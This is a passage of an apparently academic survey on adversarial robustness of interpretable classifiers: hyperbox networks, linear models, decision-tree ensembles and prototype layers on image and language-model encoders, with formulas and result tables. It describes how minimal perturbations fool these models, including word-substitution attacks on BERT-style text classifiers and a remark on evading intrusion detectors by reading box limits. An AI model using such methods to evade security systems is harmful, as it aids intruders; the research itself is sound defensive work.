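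Fuzzy ARTMAP adds up the violations, so an L-infinity attacker gains a little from every pixel. Here, an L-infinity perturbation of size ε changes D∞ by at most ε, however many features there are. The hypothesis-margin argument therefore guarantees that, as long as the scores stay above zero, such a perturbation cannot change the label if the nearest wrong box is more than 2ε farther away than the nearest correct one. In the example with two boxes, the wrong box is at distance 0.2 and the correct one at distance 0, so no change below 0.1 can flip the label. The smallest change that flips it is 0.15.

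The same formula could make the network vulnerable to L0 attacks. Changing one pixel from black to white can push an image far outside every box that requires that pixel to be dark. In Fuzzy ARTMAP, the same change alters the distance by at most 1 in a sum over 784 pixels. The shrinking step may also be a weakness because it can leave boxes of different classes touching, so a tiny change can push an input beside the shared face across it.

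These consequences follow from the geometry, and there seem to be no published attacks on fuzzy min-max networks that test them. Khuat and colleagues list noise, missing values and changing data among the open problems, but not adversarial attacks. Gao, Huang and Sun (2025), in *Fuzzy reinforced hyperbox neural network*, are still working on the networks' sensitivity to the setting that controls how far boxes expand. *A Comparative Study of Adversarial Robustness in CNN and CNN-ANFIS Architectures* (2026) examines attacks on a neural network combined with fuzzy rules, but the rules do not use hyperboxes.

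The closest models with proven guarantees are L-infinity distance nets. *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) builds networks from units that measure the L-infinity distance between their input and a stored point. Points at a given distance from the stored point form the surface of a cube, so each unit works rather like a box with equal sides. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) proves that two layers of such units can act as a nearest-neighbour classifier and certify every example in a dataset, provided that examples of different classes are far enough apart. Cube-shaped comparisons can therefore give guarantees in principle, but the boxes that a fuzzy min-max network learns may have much smaller margins.

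The lack of tests matters most in security. Khuat and colleagues describe several intrusion-detection systems based on fuzzy min-max networks, and *An Enhanced Fuzzy ARTMAP Clustering for Network Traffic Anomaly Detection* (2026) proposes Fuzzy ARTMAP for a similar purpose. An intruder has a reason to alter traffic until the system classifies it as normal. An intruder who knew the box limits could read off which measurements to change and by how much, without computing a gradient.

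## Linear models and decision trees under attack

Linear models and decision trees are at least as easy to read as a set of hyperboxes. They are also simple enough that a researcher can compute exactly how much an input can change before the prediction changes, which is often very little.

### Many small changes to one score

In a linear model, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued, tiny changes to many features can add up to a large one. With two classes, weights w and a constant b, the model's score is

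s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The label depends on whether s is positive or negative. A change of at most ε to feature i shifts the score by at most ε|wᵢ|, and an attacker can get all these shifts at once:

largest shift = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

For a linear model with score s(x) and weight vector w, the smallest L-infinity change that reaches the decision boundary is |s(x)| / ‖w‖₁. The same hyperplane formula applies to a pair of prototypes.

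Suppose an image has 784 pixels, every weight has size 0.01 and the score is 0.7. Then ‖w‖₁ is 7.84, and changing every pixel by 0.09 in the direction that lowers the score flips the label. Turning one pixel from black to white would move the score by only 0.01. Random changes of plus or minus 0.09 mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.025. A linear model can therefore handle noisy images well and still be easy to fool on purpose.

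This is why the attack on Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model for telling 3s from 7s succeeded on nearly every digit. People can still read the altered digits, and the pattern the attack adds looks nothing like a 3 or a 7. Someone could inspect every weight the model uses and still not guess how fragile it is.

The worst case has an exact formula, so training can include it without running an attack. With labels y of +1 and −1, the loss for logistic regression becomes

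log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y·s(x)))

An attacker can reduce the margin by at most ε‖w‖₁. The effect of this term fades once the margins are large, but it worsens the fit of a model that already fits the data badly. Goodfellow and colleagues also point out that no training can make a linear score flat around each training example and still different between classes, whereas a network with a hidden layer can at least represent such a function.

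The wider claim, that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, is less secure. A network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, is made of many linear pieces. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM version usually lie on different pieces, and that the line between them crosses more pieces than a line in a random direction. The argument is a proof for linear models, but at best it partly explains why deep networks are vulnerable.

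### Thresholds and boxes

Each test in a decision tree splits a region in two, parallel to the axes, so each leaf (the end of a path, which holds the label) covers a box. These boxes fill the whole space without overlapping, unlike those of Fuzzy ARTMAP. Every input therefore lies in exactly one box, and a box with a different label may be right beside it.

The branch a value takes in a decision tree depends on which side of the threshold it falls, not on how far away it is. If the threshold is 0.5, then 0.501 and 0.9 take the same branch, but lowering 0.501 by 0.001 sends it down the other branch.

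An example decision tree for loan applications uses debt and income, both scaled from 0 to 1. It approves anyone whose debt is at most 0.5. Above that, it approves only applicants whose income is above 0.6. The table shows, for each of two refused applicants, the smallest L-infinity change that would move them into each leaf.

| Leaf | Label | Debt 0.70, income 0.55 | Debt 0.90, income 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
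| Debt at most 0.5 | Approve | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Debt above 0.5, income at most 0.6 | Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Debt above 0.5, income above 0.6 | Approve | just over 0.05 | just over 0.50 |

Both applicants reached the same leaf and got the same answer, but the first can get a loan by overstating income by slightly more than 0.05, while the second has to change a feature by 0.40.

Sometimes an attack must change two features. An applicant with a debt of 0.40 and an income of 0.75 gets a loan. To reach the "refuse" leaf, debt must rise by just over 0.10 and income must fall by 0.15. The L-infinity distance is the larger of the two changes, 0.15.

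*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) turned this check into an algorithm. For each leaf with a different label, the algorithm finds how far each feature lies outside the leaf's range and takes the largest of these distances. The smallest result over all such leaves is the exact size of the smallest perturbation that changes the tree's prediction. The running time grows in proportion to the size of the tree.

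An attack that doesn't find the smallest sufficient change can make even a single decision tree look more robust than it is. One older attack searches outwards from the input's own leaf and stops at a nearby leaf with another label. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports that on a diabetes dataset, this attack needed an average change of 0.206 to fool a single tree, while the smallest sufficient change averaged 0.060.

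### Attacks on ensembles

Most applications use many trees together. A random forest trains its trees on random samples of the data and averages their predictions. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting the combined errors of the earlier trees.

In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, twenty boosted trees classified 77.3 percent of the diabetes test cases correctly, against 74.7 percent for a single tree, a difference of four patients. The single tree had at most 32 leaves, and the boosted trees had up to 640 in total. The boosted trees were easier to fool, as the exact average change needed to fool the model fell from 0.060 to 0.047. On breast cancer data, four trees were about two percentage points more accurate than one and were harder to fool, with the average change rising from 0.173 to 0.201.

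Ensembles are also much harder to verify. A single input must reach the chosen leaf in every tree, so the boxes of those leaves must overlap, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of trees. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) proved that even finding any input with a positive total score is NP-complete. The proof turns each clause of a logical formula into a tree. A satisfied clause adds 1 to the score and an unsatisfied one subtracts the total number of clauses, so the score is positive only if the input satisfies every clause.

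They could nevertheless compute the smallest successful change for realistic models with an optimisation program that represents every threshold and leaf as a variable. They compared seven models that told handwritten 2s from 6s, using 100 test images that all seven classified correctly. On clean test images, a boosted model with 1,000 trees had an error of 0.25 percent and a forest of 80 trees had 0.20 percent, while two linear models had 1.5 percent. But the tree ensembles were the easiest to fool in all four norms tested (L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity). The distances for the linear models were also exact, so weak attacks cannot explain why these models were more robust than the tree ensembles. The most robust model, a support vector machine with radial basis functions, may owe some of its lead to the attack, because the team had to use gradient descent on it rather than an exact method.

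Boosted trees are highly nonlinear in the input and also have adversarial examples, so linearity is not necessary for such examples to exist. However, like a linear model, a boosted model adds up many small contributions. An attacker who changes every pixel slightly can cross thresholds in hundreds of trees, and the effects add up.

One of the two linear models had a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, which makes a model easier to read. It was clearly more fragile than the other. Kantchelian and colleagues attribute this to its large remaining weights, since a small change to a pixel with a large weight moves the score a lot. This explanation fits attacks concentrated on a few pixels better than it fits L-infinity attacks, whose power depends on the combined size of all the weights.

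The team then tried to harden the boosted model by adding altered images before training each new tree. The attack could change up to 28 pixels per image, and over 1,000 rounds it produced more than 11 million altered images. The hardened model was the most robust of all the models against L0 attacks, but less robust than the original boosted model in the other three norms. Chen and colleagues suggest that the early trees cause this weakness, because they stay in the model but were trained without the attacks found later.

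### Training for the worst case

*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* changes how a tree picks its thresholds. Ordinary training picks the split that best separates the classes. The robust method scores each split by its worst case, assuming an attacker can move any training example within ε of the threshold to either side. In the paper's ten-point illustration, the best ordinary split is 80 percent accurate, but all ten points are close enough to the threshold for an attacker to reduce its accuracy to zero. A split on the other feature is 70 percent accurate and keeps that accuracy under attack. Finding the exact worst case is too slow, so for boosted trees the method checks only four cases: the points within ε all stay where they are, all go to the left, all go to the right, or all switch sides.

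On MNIST, with 200 boosted trees, the average L-infinity change needed to fool the model rose from 0.072 to 0.373, and accuracy stayed at 98.0 percent. These distances come from a black-box attack, which can overstate robustness. On the smaller task of telling 2s from 6s, where Chen and colleagues also computed exact values, the attack gave 0.168 for the ordinary model, but the exact value was 0.064. The exact value still rose substantially, to 0.315.

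Accuracy fell more on some tabular data. On an RNA dataset, it fell from 96.5 to 88.0 percent, while the exact average distance rose only from 0.034 to 0.054. For a single tree on the diabetes data, the distance more than tripled to 0.203, but accuracy fell from 74.7 to 68.8 percent. That is not far above the 66.0 percent that Yang and colleagues got on diabetes data by always giving the same answer.

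Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, trained boosted trees on a guarantee instead of an approximation. Let F be the sum of the trees fₜ, and y the correct label, +1 or −1. Then

min over δ of y·F(x + δ) ≥ Σₜ min over δ of y·fₜ(x + δ)

The right side lets the attacker choose a different change δ for every tree, which no real attacker can do. If the total is still positive, no allowed change can flip the label. Computing each term only requires checking the leaves the attacker can reach. For stumps, which are trees with a single test, grouping the terms by feature makes the result exact, because changing one feature doesn't affect the terms for the others. The same reasoning gives ε‖w‖₁ for a linear model.

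The table gives results for boosted trees of depth 4, with exact robust errors under L-infinity attacks.

| Dataset and budget | Ordinary, clean error | Ordinary, robust error | Robust, clean error | Robust, robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 against 6, 0.3 | 0.4% | 89.6% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| Sandals against sneakers, 0.1 | 1.7% | 99.8% | 3.6% | 8.0% |
| Diabetes, 0.05 | 22.7% | 55.2% | 27.3% | 35.7% |
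| RNA, 0.025 | 3.4% | 37.6% | 6.9% | 21.3% |
| Speed signs, 30 against 70, 8/255 | 14.2% | 31.4% | 13.8% | 20.9% |

This training also made the models easier to verify. On the 2s and 6s, the quick bound on the ordinary model's robust error was 100 percent, while the true error was 89.6 percent. For the robust model, the bound was 4.1 percent and the true error was 3.8 percent.

The models' readability helped reveal the ordinary model's weakness. Andriushchenko and Hein plotted all the thresholds in the models that distinguish 2s from 6s. Many of the ordinary model's thresholds were close to 0 or 1, where more than 80 percent of MNIST's pixel values lie, so a slight change to a black or white pixel could move it across a threshold. Nearly all the robust model's thresholds were between 0.3 and 0.7. This check can be done before any attack and doesn't require reading hundreds of trees.

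It also suggests why the MNIST results are so good. A threshold near the middle of the pixel range does much the same as rounding pixels to black or white, and in Schott and colleagues' tests, rounding alone gave a plain network considerable L-infinity robustness. Such thresholds help less on CIFAR-10. There, the same method produced the robust boosted trees that beat GLVQ in the certified comparison but still mislabelled most clean photographs.

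### Faster proofs and newer tests

Exact verification is still slow for large ensembles. For a robustly trained MNIST model with 200 trees, the optimisation approach took about 10 minutes per image. Chen and colleagues reduced this to 12.6 seconds by combining the trees in groups and discarding sets of leaves whose boxes do not overlap. Their method gives a lower bound rather than an exact result. It proved that 78 percent of test images stay correctly classified under any perturbation within a budget of 0.2.

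*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) proposed restricting the ensemble to make verification easy. In a "large-spread" ensemble, thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than twice the attacker's budget apart. No change within the budget can cross both, so the attacker can use each feature against at most one tree, and the trees can be checked separately. The restriction slightly reduced accuracy, but robustness was usually higher.

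*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to boosting. Exact verification takes polynomial time against L-infinity attackers but stays NP-hard for the other norms. An L-infinity attacker can use the full budget on every feature, but an L1 or L2 attacker has to divide one budget among the trees, and finding the best division is hard. The paper's algorithm for those norms is still fast in practice.

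A proof can also fail to cover the model or the input changes of interest. *Kernel of Partition Paths* (2026) builds a linear model from the paths that inputs take through a forest. Its certificates apply to that linear model and to distances between paths, not to the forest or to changes in the original features. Matrix LVQ's margins had a similar problem.

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) compared eight training methods on six datasets with exact verification. Ordinary boosted trees and one variant designed for robustness were the quickest to verify, about ten times faster than forests, but they were among the least robust, so fast verification does not imply robustness. Verification time grew roughly exponentially with both the depth and the number of trees. On the larger datasets, deeper trees were also less robust, while the number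 of trees had no clear effect on robustness.

The most dramatic results were on credit card and payment fraud data, where an attack budget of only 0.00015 cut an ordinary forest's accuracy from 77 to 10 percent and that of ordinary boosted trees from 76 to 3 percent. Groot, a method that trains forests with robust splits, fell only from 77 to 76 percent, and Andriushchenko and Hein's method stayed at 78 percent. These last two figures need some caution because a model that mostly predicts the more common class also loses no accuracy under attack, and Gerlach and colleagues suspect that some of their ordinary boosted trees moved towards this behaviour. On census data about income, by contrast, every method that finished kept at least 81 percent accuracy under attack, and the ordinary forest lost only one point.

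Trees can still appear robust when they are tested with an unsuitable attack. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) tested boosted trees that detect phishing addresses, with attack budgets of up to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. Under ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients from small changes to the input, accuracy averaged 98.0 percent over the budgets, compared with 98.1 percent on clean data. Under a random search, it averaged 36.2 percent. Giving ZOO ten times as many steps made no difference, because the gradients it estimates between thresholds are close to zero. However, many of the features can take only two or three values, so some of the successful changes correspond to no real web address.

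An operator with several small trees to choose from can defend against some attacks by switching between them, which keeps the model readable. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) studied sets of sparse trees that are all nearly as accurate as the best one. It tested the other trees on every altered input that fooled the best tree. The trees whose predictions differed most from the best tree's resisted these inputs best. This is a transfer attack, so switching trees helps only while the attacker does not know which one is in use. An attacker who does know can search that tree for the nearest wrong leaf as easily as any other.

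## Comparisons that change only the decision layer

Deep prototype networks classify photographs far better than models that compare pixels directly, but any robustness they have could come from the encoder or from the comparison with prototypes. To measure what the comparison adds, researchers have to keep the encoder fixed and change only the decision layer, which turns the encoder's vector into a label.

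### How an encoder changes a guarantee

Suppose an encoder φ maps an image x to the vector φ(x), and the hypothesis margin at φ(x) is 1. If changing the image by 0.05 can move the vector by 3, an attacker may be able to cross the decision boundary with an image change far smaller than the margin. Ordinary training does not rule this out.

The margin is not meaningful on its own. Multiplying every encoded vector and every prototype by 100 raises the margin from 1 to 100, but the predictions stay the same and the same attack still works.

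The missing piece is a limit on how far the encoder can stretch distances. Khan and colleagues prove that such a limit carries the guarantee back to the image. Let r be a distance around φ(x) within which the label stays constant, and suppose the encoder stretches distances from x by at most a factor L. Then no change to the image of size r/L or less can alter the label. For any altered image x′ within that distance,

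‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ L · (r/L) = r

so the altered vector is still in the region where the label is constant. With a radius of 1 and a stretch of at most 10, the guarantee covers image changes up to 0.1. Multiplying all the vectors by 100 gives a radius of 100 and a stretch of 1,000, and the guarantee is still 0.1.

The limit has to hold for every image within r/L of x, because an attacker will search for any image that violates it. The norms also have to match. Khan and colleagues measure both distances in L2, but most of their attacks have an L-infinity budget. On MNIST, an L-infinity budget of 0.20 allows an L2 change of up to 5.6, so r/L would have to be at least 5.6 to cover every change the budget allows.

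They call the theorem "somewhat trivial", and it holds for any decision layer with a guarantee in the encoded space. It is difficult to use in practice because an encoder that stretches distances less usually also brings the classes closer together, so r shrinks along with L.

### Three decision layers on the same encoder

Khan and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. They shrank the Imagenette images to 64 by 64 pixels. Their encoders were small. The one for MNIST had two convolutional layers and produced 16 numbers per image, and those for photographs had three layers and produced 64.

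They first trained each encoder together with an ordinary linear layer, then froze it and tried three decision layers on top. The first was the linear layer from the initial training. The second was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which places its boundaries to leave a wide gap between classes. The third was GLVQ with one prototype per class. They then repeated everything with an encoder that had a Lipschitz penalty during training. For each training image x, the penalty uses a noisy copy y and adds a term to the loss:

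max(0, ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² − L²‖x − y‖²)

The term is zero if the encoder stretches the distance between the two images by at most L, which the team set to 0.032. This takes much less computation than adversarial training, because random noise replaces the search for a damaging change. The table shows the percentage of unaltered images that each model classified correctly, averaged over five splits of the data.

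| Encoder | Decision layer | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Linear | 98.2 | 79.0 | 73.2 |
| Ordinary | SVM | 98.3 | 78.8 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary | GLVQ | 97.8 | 79.2 | 76.4 |
| Penalised | Linear | 98.4 | 76.3 | 65.2 |
| Penalised | SVM | 98.5 | 76.8 | 68.4 |
| Penalised | GLVQ | 98.1 | 76.5 | 67.2 |

Using prototypes lowered accuracy by less than two points with every encoder. The penalty had no effect on accuracy on MNIST but reduced it by 2 to 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 8 to 10 points on Imagenette.

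The clearest gain in robustness was on MNIST. At an L-infinity budget of 0.20, GLVQ on the penalised encoder kept about 53 percent accuracy under PGD, while all three models on the ordinary encoder fell to nearly zero. The penalty also nearly doubled the average L2 change that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed to fool each model, from 1.57 to 2.93 for GLVQ and from 0.91 to 1.79 for the linear layer and the SVM. Fooling GLVQ took a larger change on both encoders.

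Khan and colleagues suggest that the combined model fails on MNIST only when a person might no longer recognise the digit. That seems too generous, because the model mislabels nearly half the digits at a perturbation budget of 0.20, and people could still read the digits that Goodfellow and colleagues altered by 0.25. Adversarial training had also given an MNIST network much higher accuracy at an even larger budget.

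The results were weaker on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs. The combined model had the highest accuracy under PGD, but the average L2 change that fooled GLVQ was 0.194 both with and without the penalty. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image's 3,072 colour values, shifts each value by less than one step on a scale from 0 to 255.

On Imagenette, the penalty raised GLVQ's average only from 0.387 to 0.414, and this attack gave unstable results there. The ordinary linear model's average moved from 0.36 to 0.46 between two runs, which is a larger change than the penalty made, and 0.46 is above both GLVQ averages. Under PGD, the SVM on the penalised encoder did best on Imagenette over the range where accuracy was still substantial, with GLVQ second.

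### How often the encoder exceeded its limit

The penalty discourages stretching but does not prevent it. At the settings used for these results, the encoder exceeded the limit of 0.032 on 25 percent of sampled image pairs from MNIST, 95 percent from CIFAR-10 and 55 percent from Imagenette. The theorem therefore provides no certificate here, and all the robustness figures come only from attacks.

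A heavier penalty reduces the violations, but on photographs it soon makes the classifier much less accurate. The table shows how often the encoder exceeded the limit, followed by clean accuracy, for three penalty weights. Khan and colleagues used a weight of 10 for their main results.

| Penalty weight | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% / 98.5% | 100% / 78.1% | 98% / 76.4% |
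| 10 | 25% / 98.3% | 95% / 75.5% | 55% / 66.5% |
| 100 | 4% / 98.1% | 40% / 67.0% | 13% / 30.7% |

Even a violation rate of zero would prove little, because random noise is a poor way to find the largest stretch. For example, an MNIST encoder could stretch changes in one direction by a factor of 10 and ignore the other 783 directions. Random noise lies mostly in the ignored directions, so the typical stretch in a sample would be about 10/√784, or 0.36, but L would be 10 and an attacker would use the stretched direction. The average stretch that Khan and colleagues measured, 0.028 on MNIST and 0.081 on CIFAR-10, is likewise only a lower bound on L.

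The choice of L also mattered less than the theorem suggests. Setting L to 0, which penalises every distance between an image and its noisy copy, gave nearly the same training curves as setting it to 0.032, so the penalty seems to shrink distances in general rather than enforce a particular limit. When L was 0.707 or above, the penalty had almost no effect because the ordinary encoder already stretched random noise by less than that.

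This casts doubt on an earlier version of the work, Khalid and Paaßen's April 2026 conference paper *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training*. That paper set L to 1, compared linear and GLVQ layers under FGSM only, and reported that GLVQ with the penalty consistently beat the other three combinations on all three datasets. According to the later paper, the team mistakenly included the penalty in the loss that the attack maximized in preliminary experiments with L = 1. The attack then used part of its budget to raise the penalty instead of changing the label, which made the model look much more robust than it was. The conference results are probably among those affected, since a penalty with L = 1 should hardly have changed the encoder.

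### The attack changed along with the layer

Freezing the encoder rules out the possibility that GLVQ did better because its encoder had learned better features. Khan and colleagues attribute GLVQ's lead to the hypothesis margin, which they say a linear layer lacks. But with one prototype per class and L2 distance, GLVQ is itself a linear classifier. For an encoded vector z and a prototype's encoded vector w,

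‖z − w‖² = ‖z‖² − 2w·z + ‖w‖²

The term ‖z‖² is the same for every class, so the closest prototype is the one with the highest 2w·z − ‖w‖², a linear score. All three decision layers therefore divide the encoded space with flat boundaries, and the hyperplane formula gives the exact distance to the boundary for each.

That leaves two explanations for GLVQ's lead. Its training may put the flat boundaries in better places, or the attacks may have worked less well against it. The SVM also trains for a wide gap between classes but was less robust than GLVQ in most of the tests, a result Khan and colleagues list as unexplained. They attacked the linear layer and the SVM using cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks, but attacked GLVQ using the GLVQ loss. They started each PGD attack from a single random point and did not run AutoAttack. The attacks could also have made the linear layers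 look more robust than they are, because an attack on cross-entropy can stall when a model is very confident.

A direct test would be to rewrite the GLVQ layer as a linear layer and attack all three with the same loss. The team had already converted the SVM this way so that gradient attacks would work on it.

The design also doesn't test encoders trained together with prototypes, the usual approach in deep prototype networks, because each encoder learned its features with a linear layer. Encoders with two or three convolutional layers are a poor guide to large pretrained ones, which may stretch distances quite differently.

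The prototypes' readability is also uncertain. They start as training images, and gradient descent through the encoder then adjusts their pixels. Adversarial examples are made in much the same way, so a prototype could still look like its original photograph while its encoded vector has moved far from the photograph's.

### Prototype layers on language models

Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Text Classification*, made a similar comparison using larger, pretrained language models (BERT, BART and Electra) as encoders. They froze all but the last layer of each encoder. One version of each model had an ordinary decision layer. The other measured the encoded text's distance from each of 2 to 64 prototypes and fed those distances into a linear layer. They trained the last encoder layer separately in each version, so this comparison isolates the decision layer less strictly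 than the one on images.

The models classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, AG News articles into four topics, and Wikipedia articles from DBPedia into nine categories. Five attacks altered the texts in ways meant to preserve their meaning. TextFooler and PWWS replace words with synonyms, DeepWordBug introduces typing errors, TextBugger does both, and BAE uses a language model to suggest words that fit the context. All five were black-box attacks, which used the models' outputs but not their weights.

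In the targeted tests, each attack ran directly against the model under test. The table shows the percentage of TextFooler attacks that succeeded. For the prototype models, it gives both the result with the best training settings and the average over all the settings tried.

| Task | Encoder | Ordinary layer | Prototypes, best | Prototypes, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | BART | 76.5 | 62.2 | 76.2 |
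| | BERT | 88.8 | 70.5 | 82.1 |
| | Electra | 87.9 | 70.2 | 80.0 |
| DBPedia | BART | 71.9 | 45.5 | 49.4 |
| | BERT | 61.3 | 41.0 | 51.3 |
| | Electra | 75.3 | 35.6 | 46.5 |
| IMDB | BART | 100.0 | 73.1 | 88.5 |
| | BERT | 99.9 | 79.8 | 92.4 |
| | Electra | 99.3 | 78.0 | 86.2 |

The average prototype model is a fairer comparison with the ordinary model than the best one is. Sourati and colleagues chose the best settings from as many as 270 combinations by how well the models resisted the attacks, but made no such selection for the ordinary models. The average prototype model beat the ordinary one in 44 of the 45 combinations of task, encoder and attack, and tied in the other. Both had about the same accuracy on unaltered text on these three tasks.

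The static tests were less favourable to the prototype models. They were transfer attacks, using a fixed collection of altered texts that had fooled three other language models. With the best settings, the prototype models were more accurate than the ordinary ones in 93.7 percent of conditions, but this fell to 31.2 percent on average over the settings. Prototypes did help on average on a set of 148 altered film-review sentences that people had checked, raising accuracy from 29.8 to 37.6 percent for BART, from 42.0 to 47.1 for BERT and from 44.3 to 56.4 for Electra.

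Prototypes help consistently only when the attack targets the model itself. Sourati and colleagues attribute the benefit to comparing inputs with class centres, but that should also help against transferred texts. The prototype layer may instead disrupt the attack's search. These attacks use changes in the model's confidence to choose which words to alter, so a layer whose confidence is a poor guide would slow them down without moving the decision boundary further away. A white-box attack could help distinguish between the two explanations.

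Adding altered texts to the training data was usually a better defence than using a prototype model. In the static tests, ordinary models trained this way beat the best prototype models in 71.2 percent of conditions, although they needed extra data.

Sourati and colleagues also found that the prototype models outperformed GPT-4o and Llama 3, but this is weak evidence that they are more robust, because the prototype models had trained on the tasks while the two large models received only a prompt. GPT-4o classified 71.4 percent of the unaltered AG News articles correctly and scored higher on four of the five altered sets.

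Pulling training examples more tightly around the prototypes clearly made the models easier to fool, as did using only two prototypes. Beyond two, adding prototypes made little difference. The choice of distance measure, the weight on keeping prototypes close to real examples and the weight on keeping them apart had no clear effect. Tight clusters and few prototypes should make a model easier to read, so readability and robustness may conflict somewhat here.

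### Decision layers that weigh several prototypes

Many deep prototype networks, including ProtoPNet and most of its descendants, convert distances into similarity scores and pass these to a linear layer instead of simply choosing the nearest prototype. Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* that this makes the decision layer a radial basis function network. A less similar prototype with a large weight can then outweigh the most similar one, which is how PIPNet, one of these descendants, misclassified a fish crow as a raven. The hypothesis margin does not apply to such a layer, even in the encoded space, so there is no radius r to divide by L.

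The paper proposes a layer with its own guarantee, in which the weights for each class add up to 1. The simplest version shows the idea. Let the similarity to a prototype at distance d be exp(−d/σ), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls, and let each class score be a weighted average of similarities. If the input moves by r, no distance changes by more than r, so no score changes by more than a factor of exp(r/σ). The correct class therefore stays ahead of a rival as long as

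r < (σ/2) · ln(correct score / rival score)

With σ = 1 and scores of 0.6 and 0.2, the guarantee is 0.55. The full layer can also use a feature's absence as evidence for a class, which makes the formula longer. Replacing only PIPNet's final layer with the new one raised clean accuracy on a bird species dataset from 84.3 to 87.8 percent.

The robustness tests used shallow models on MNIST. These models have no encoder and differ only in how they use distances to reach a decision. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent on clean digits, its accuracy under AutoAttack at an L2 budget of 1, and the accuracy proved by its guarantee. The tangent version uses flat surfaces, as tangent LVQ does.

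| Model | Clean | AutoAttack | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ, two prototypes per class | 80.5 | 59.6 | 32.3 |
| Ordinary radial basis network | 92.2 | 61.9 | none |
| New layer | 87.4 | 68.1 | 0.2 |
| New layer, trained for the guarantee | 87.8 | 62.8 | 15.2 |
| New layer, tangent | 95.9 | 84.5 | 0.0 |

Training for the guarantee mostly tightened the proof. It raised the proved accuracy by 15 points but lowered accuracy under attack by 5. The tangent version was the most robust in practice, although the proof covered none of its predictions. Saralajew and colleagues say it is unclear why even the models without robust training held up so well.

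For a deep model, the same proof covers only changes to the encoded vector. The AutoAttack results therefore apply to the shallow layer, and extending them to the bird classifier would require a limit on how much its encoder can increase the distance between inputs.

### Pushing the prototypes apart

Several teams have tried to make deep prototype models robust by arranging the encoded space so that images lie close to their class's prototype and prototypes lie far apart. The composition theorem shows why this may not work. Moving the prototypes apart increases r, but if the encoder does this by stretching distances more, L also grows and the guarantee stays the same.

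Serban, Poll and Visser (2021), in *Deep Repulsive Prototypes for Adversarial Robustness*, chose widely separated prototypes before training and then trained a network to place each image near the prototype for its class. Without adversarial training, the network had 92.0 percent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy fell to 51.3 percent under 20-step PGD at a budget of 8/255, and to 48.4 percent with 100 steps.

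These figures would match early adversarial training with much less computation, which is a reason to doubt them. Serban and colleagues note that earlier defences based on class centres had failed when other researchers attacked them properly. They tested their own model with PGD and transferred examples, but a model with masked gradients can do well against both.

Mygdalis and Pitas (2022), in *Hyperspherical class prototypes for adversarial robustness*, enclose each class in a sphere around its prototype and push the other classes' centres away. They report much better resistance to white-box attacks with no loss of clean accuracy, but white-box attacks are not necessarily adaptive.

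The best-tested model of this kind is an adversarially trained version of Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes. *A Deep Positive-Negative Prototype Approach to Integrated Prototypical Discriminative Learning* (2025) introduced the original model, in which each class's prototype also serves as that class's weights in the decision layer, and the prototypes of rival classes act as negative examples. Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025) added adversarial training in *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*. In their version, only clean images update the prototypes, while the encoder learns from both clean and adversarial images.

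The table compares the result with four other forms of adversarial training on the same network, ResNet-18, giving percentage accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack at 8/255. Of these, TRADES penalises differences between the predictions for an image and its altered copy, MART gives extra weight to images the network gets wrong, and hypersphere embedding fixes the lengths of both the encoded vectors and the class weights.

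| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 83.78 | 48.20 | 57.91 | 24.98 |
| Hypersphere embedding | 80.28 | 47.29 | 57.11 | 25.73 |
| TRADES | 81.38 | 49.00 | 57.99 | 25.06 |
| MART | 79.60 | 48.18 | 53.64 | 25.61 |
| Positive-negative prototypes | 84.63 | 49.18 | 59.77 | 25.39 |

The prototypes led on clean accuracy, by 0.85 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.78 on CIFAR-100. Under attack, they correctly classified 18 more images than TRADES out of 10,000 on CIFAR-10, and came third on CIFAR-100.

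A weak attack probably doesn't explain these figures. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues also ran PGD on the model's full training loss, which lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy only slightly, from 53.68 to 53.39 percent. Raising the number of steps from 20 to 500 lowered it from 53.33 to 52.45 percent. AutoAttack was stronger than any of these.

The training separated the prototypes almost as far as geometry allows. With ten directions, the closest two can be at most 96.4 degrees apart. On CIFAR-10, the closest two prototypes were 94.5 degrees apart, compared with 64.9 degrees for the class weights after standard adversarial training. With this wider separation, accuracy under AutoAttack was less than one percentage point higher.

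## Attacks that change the explanation
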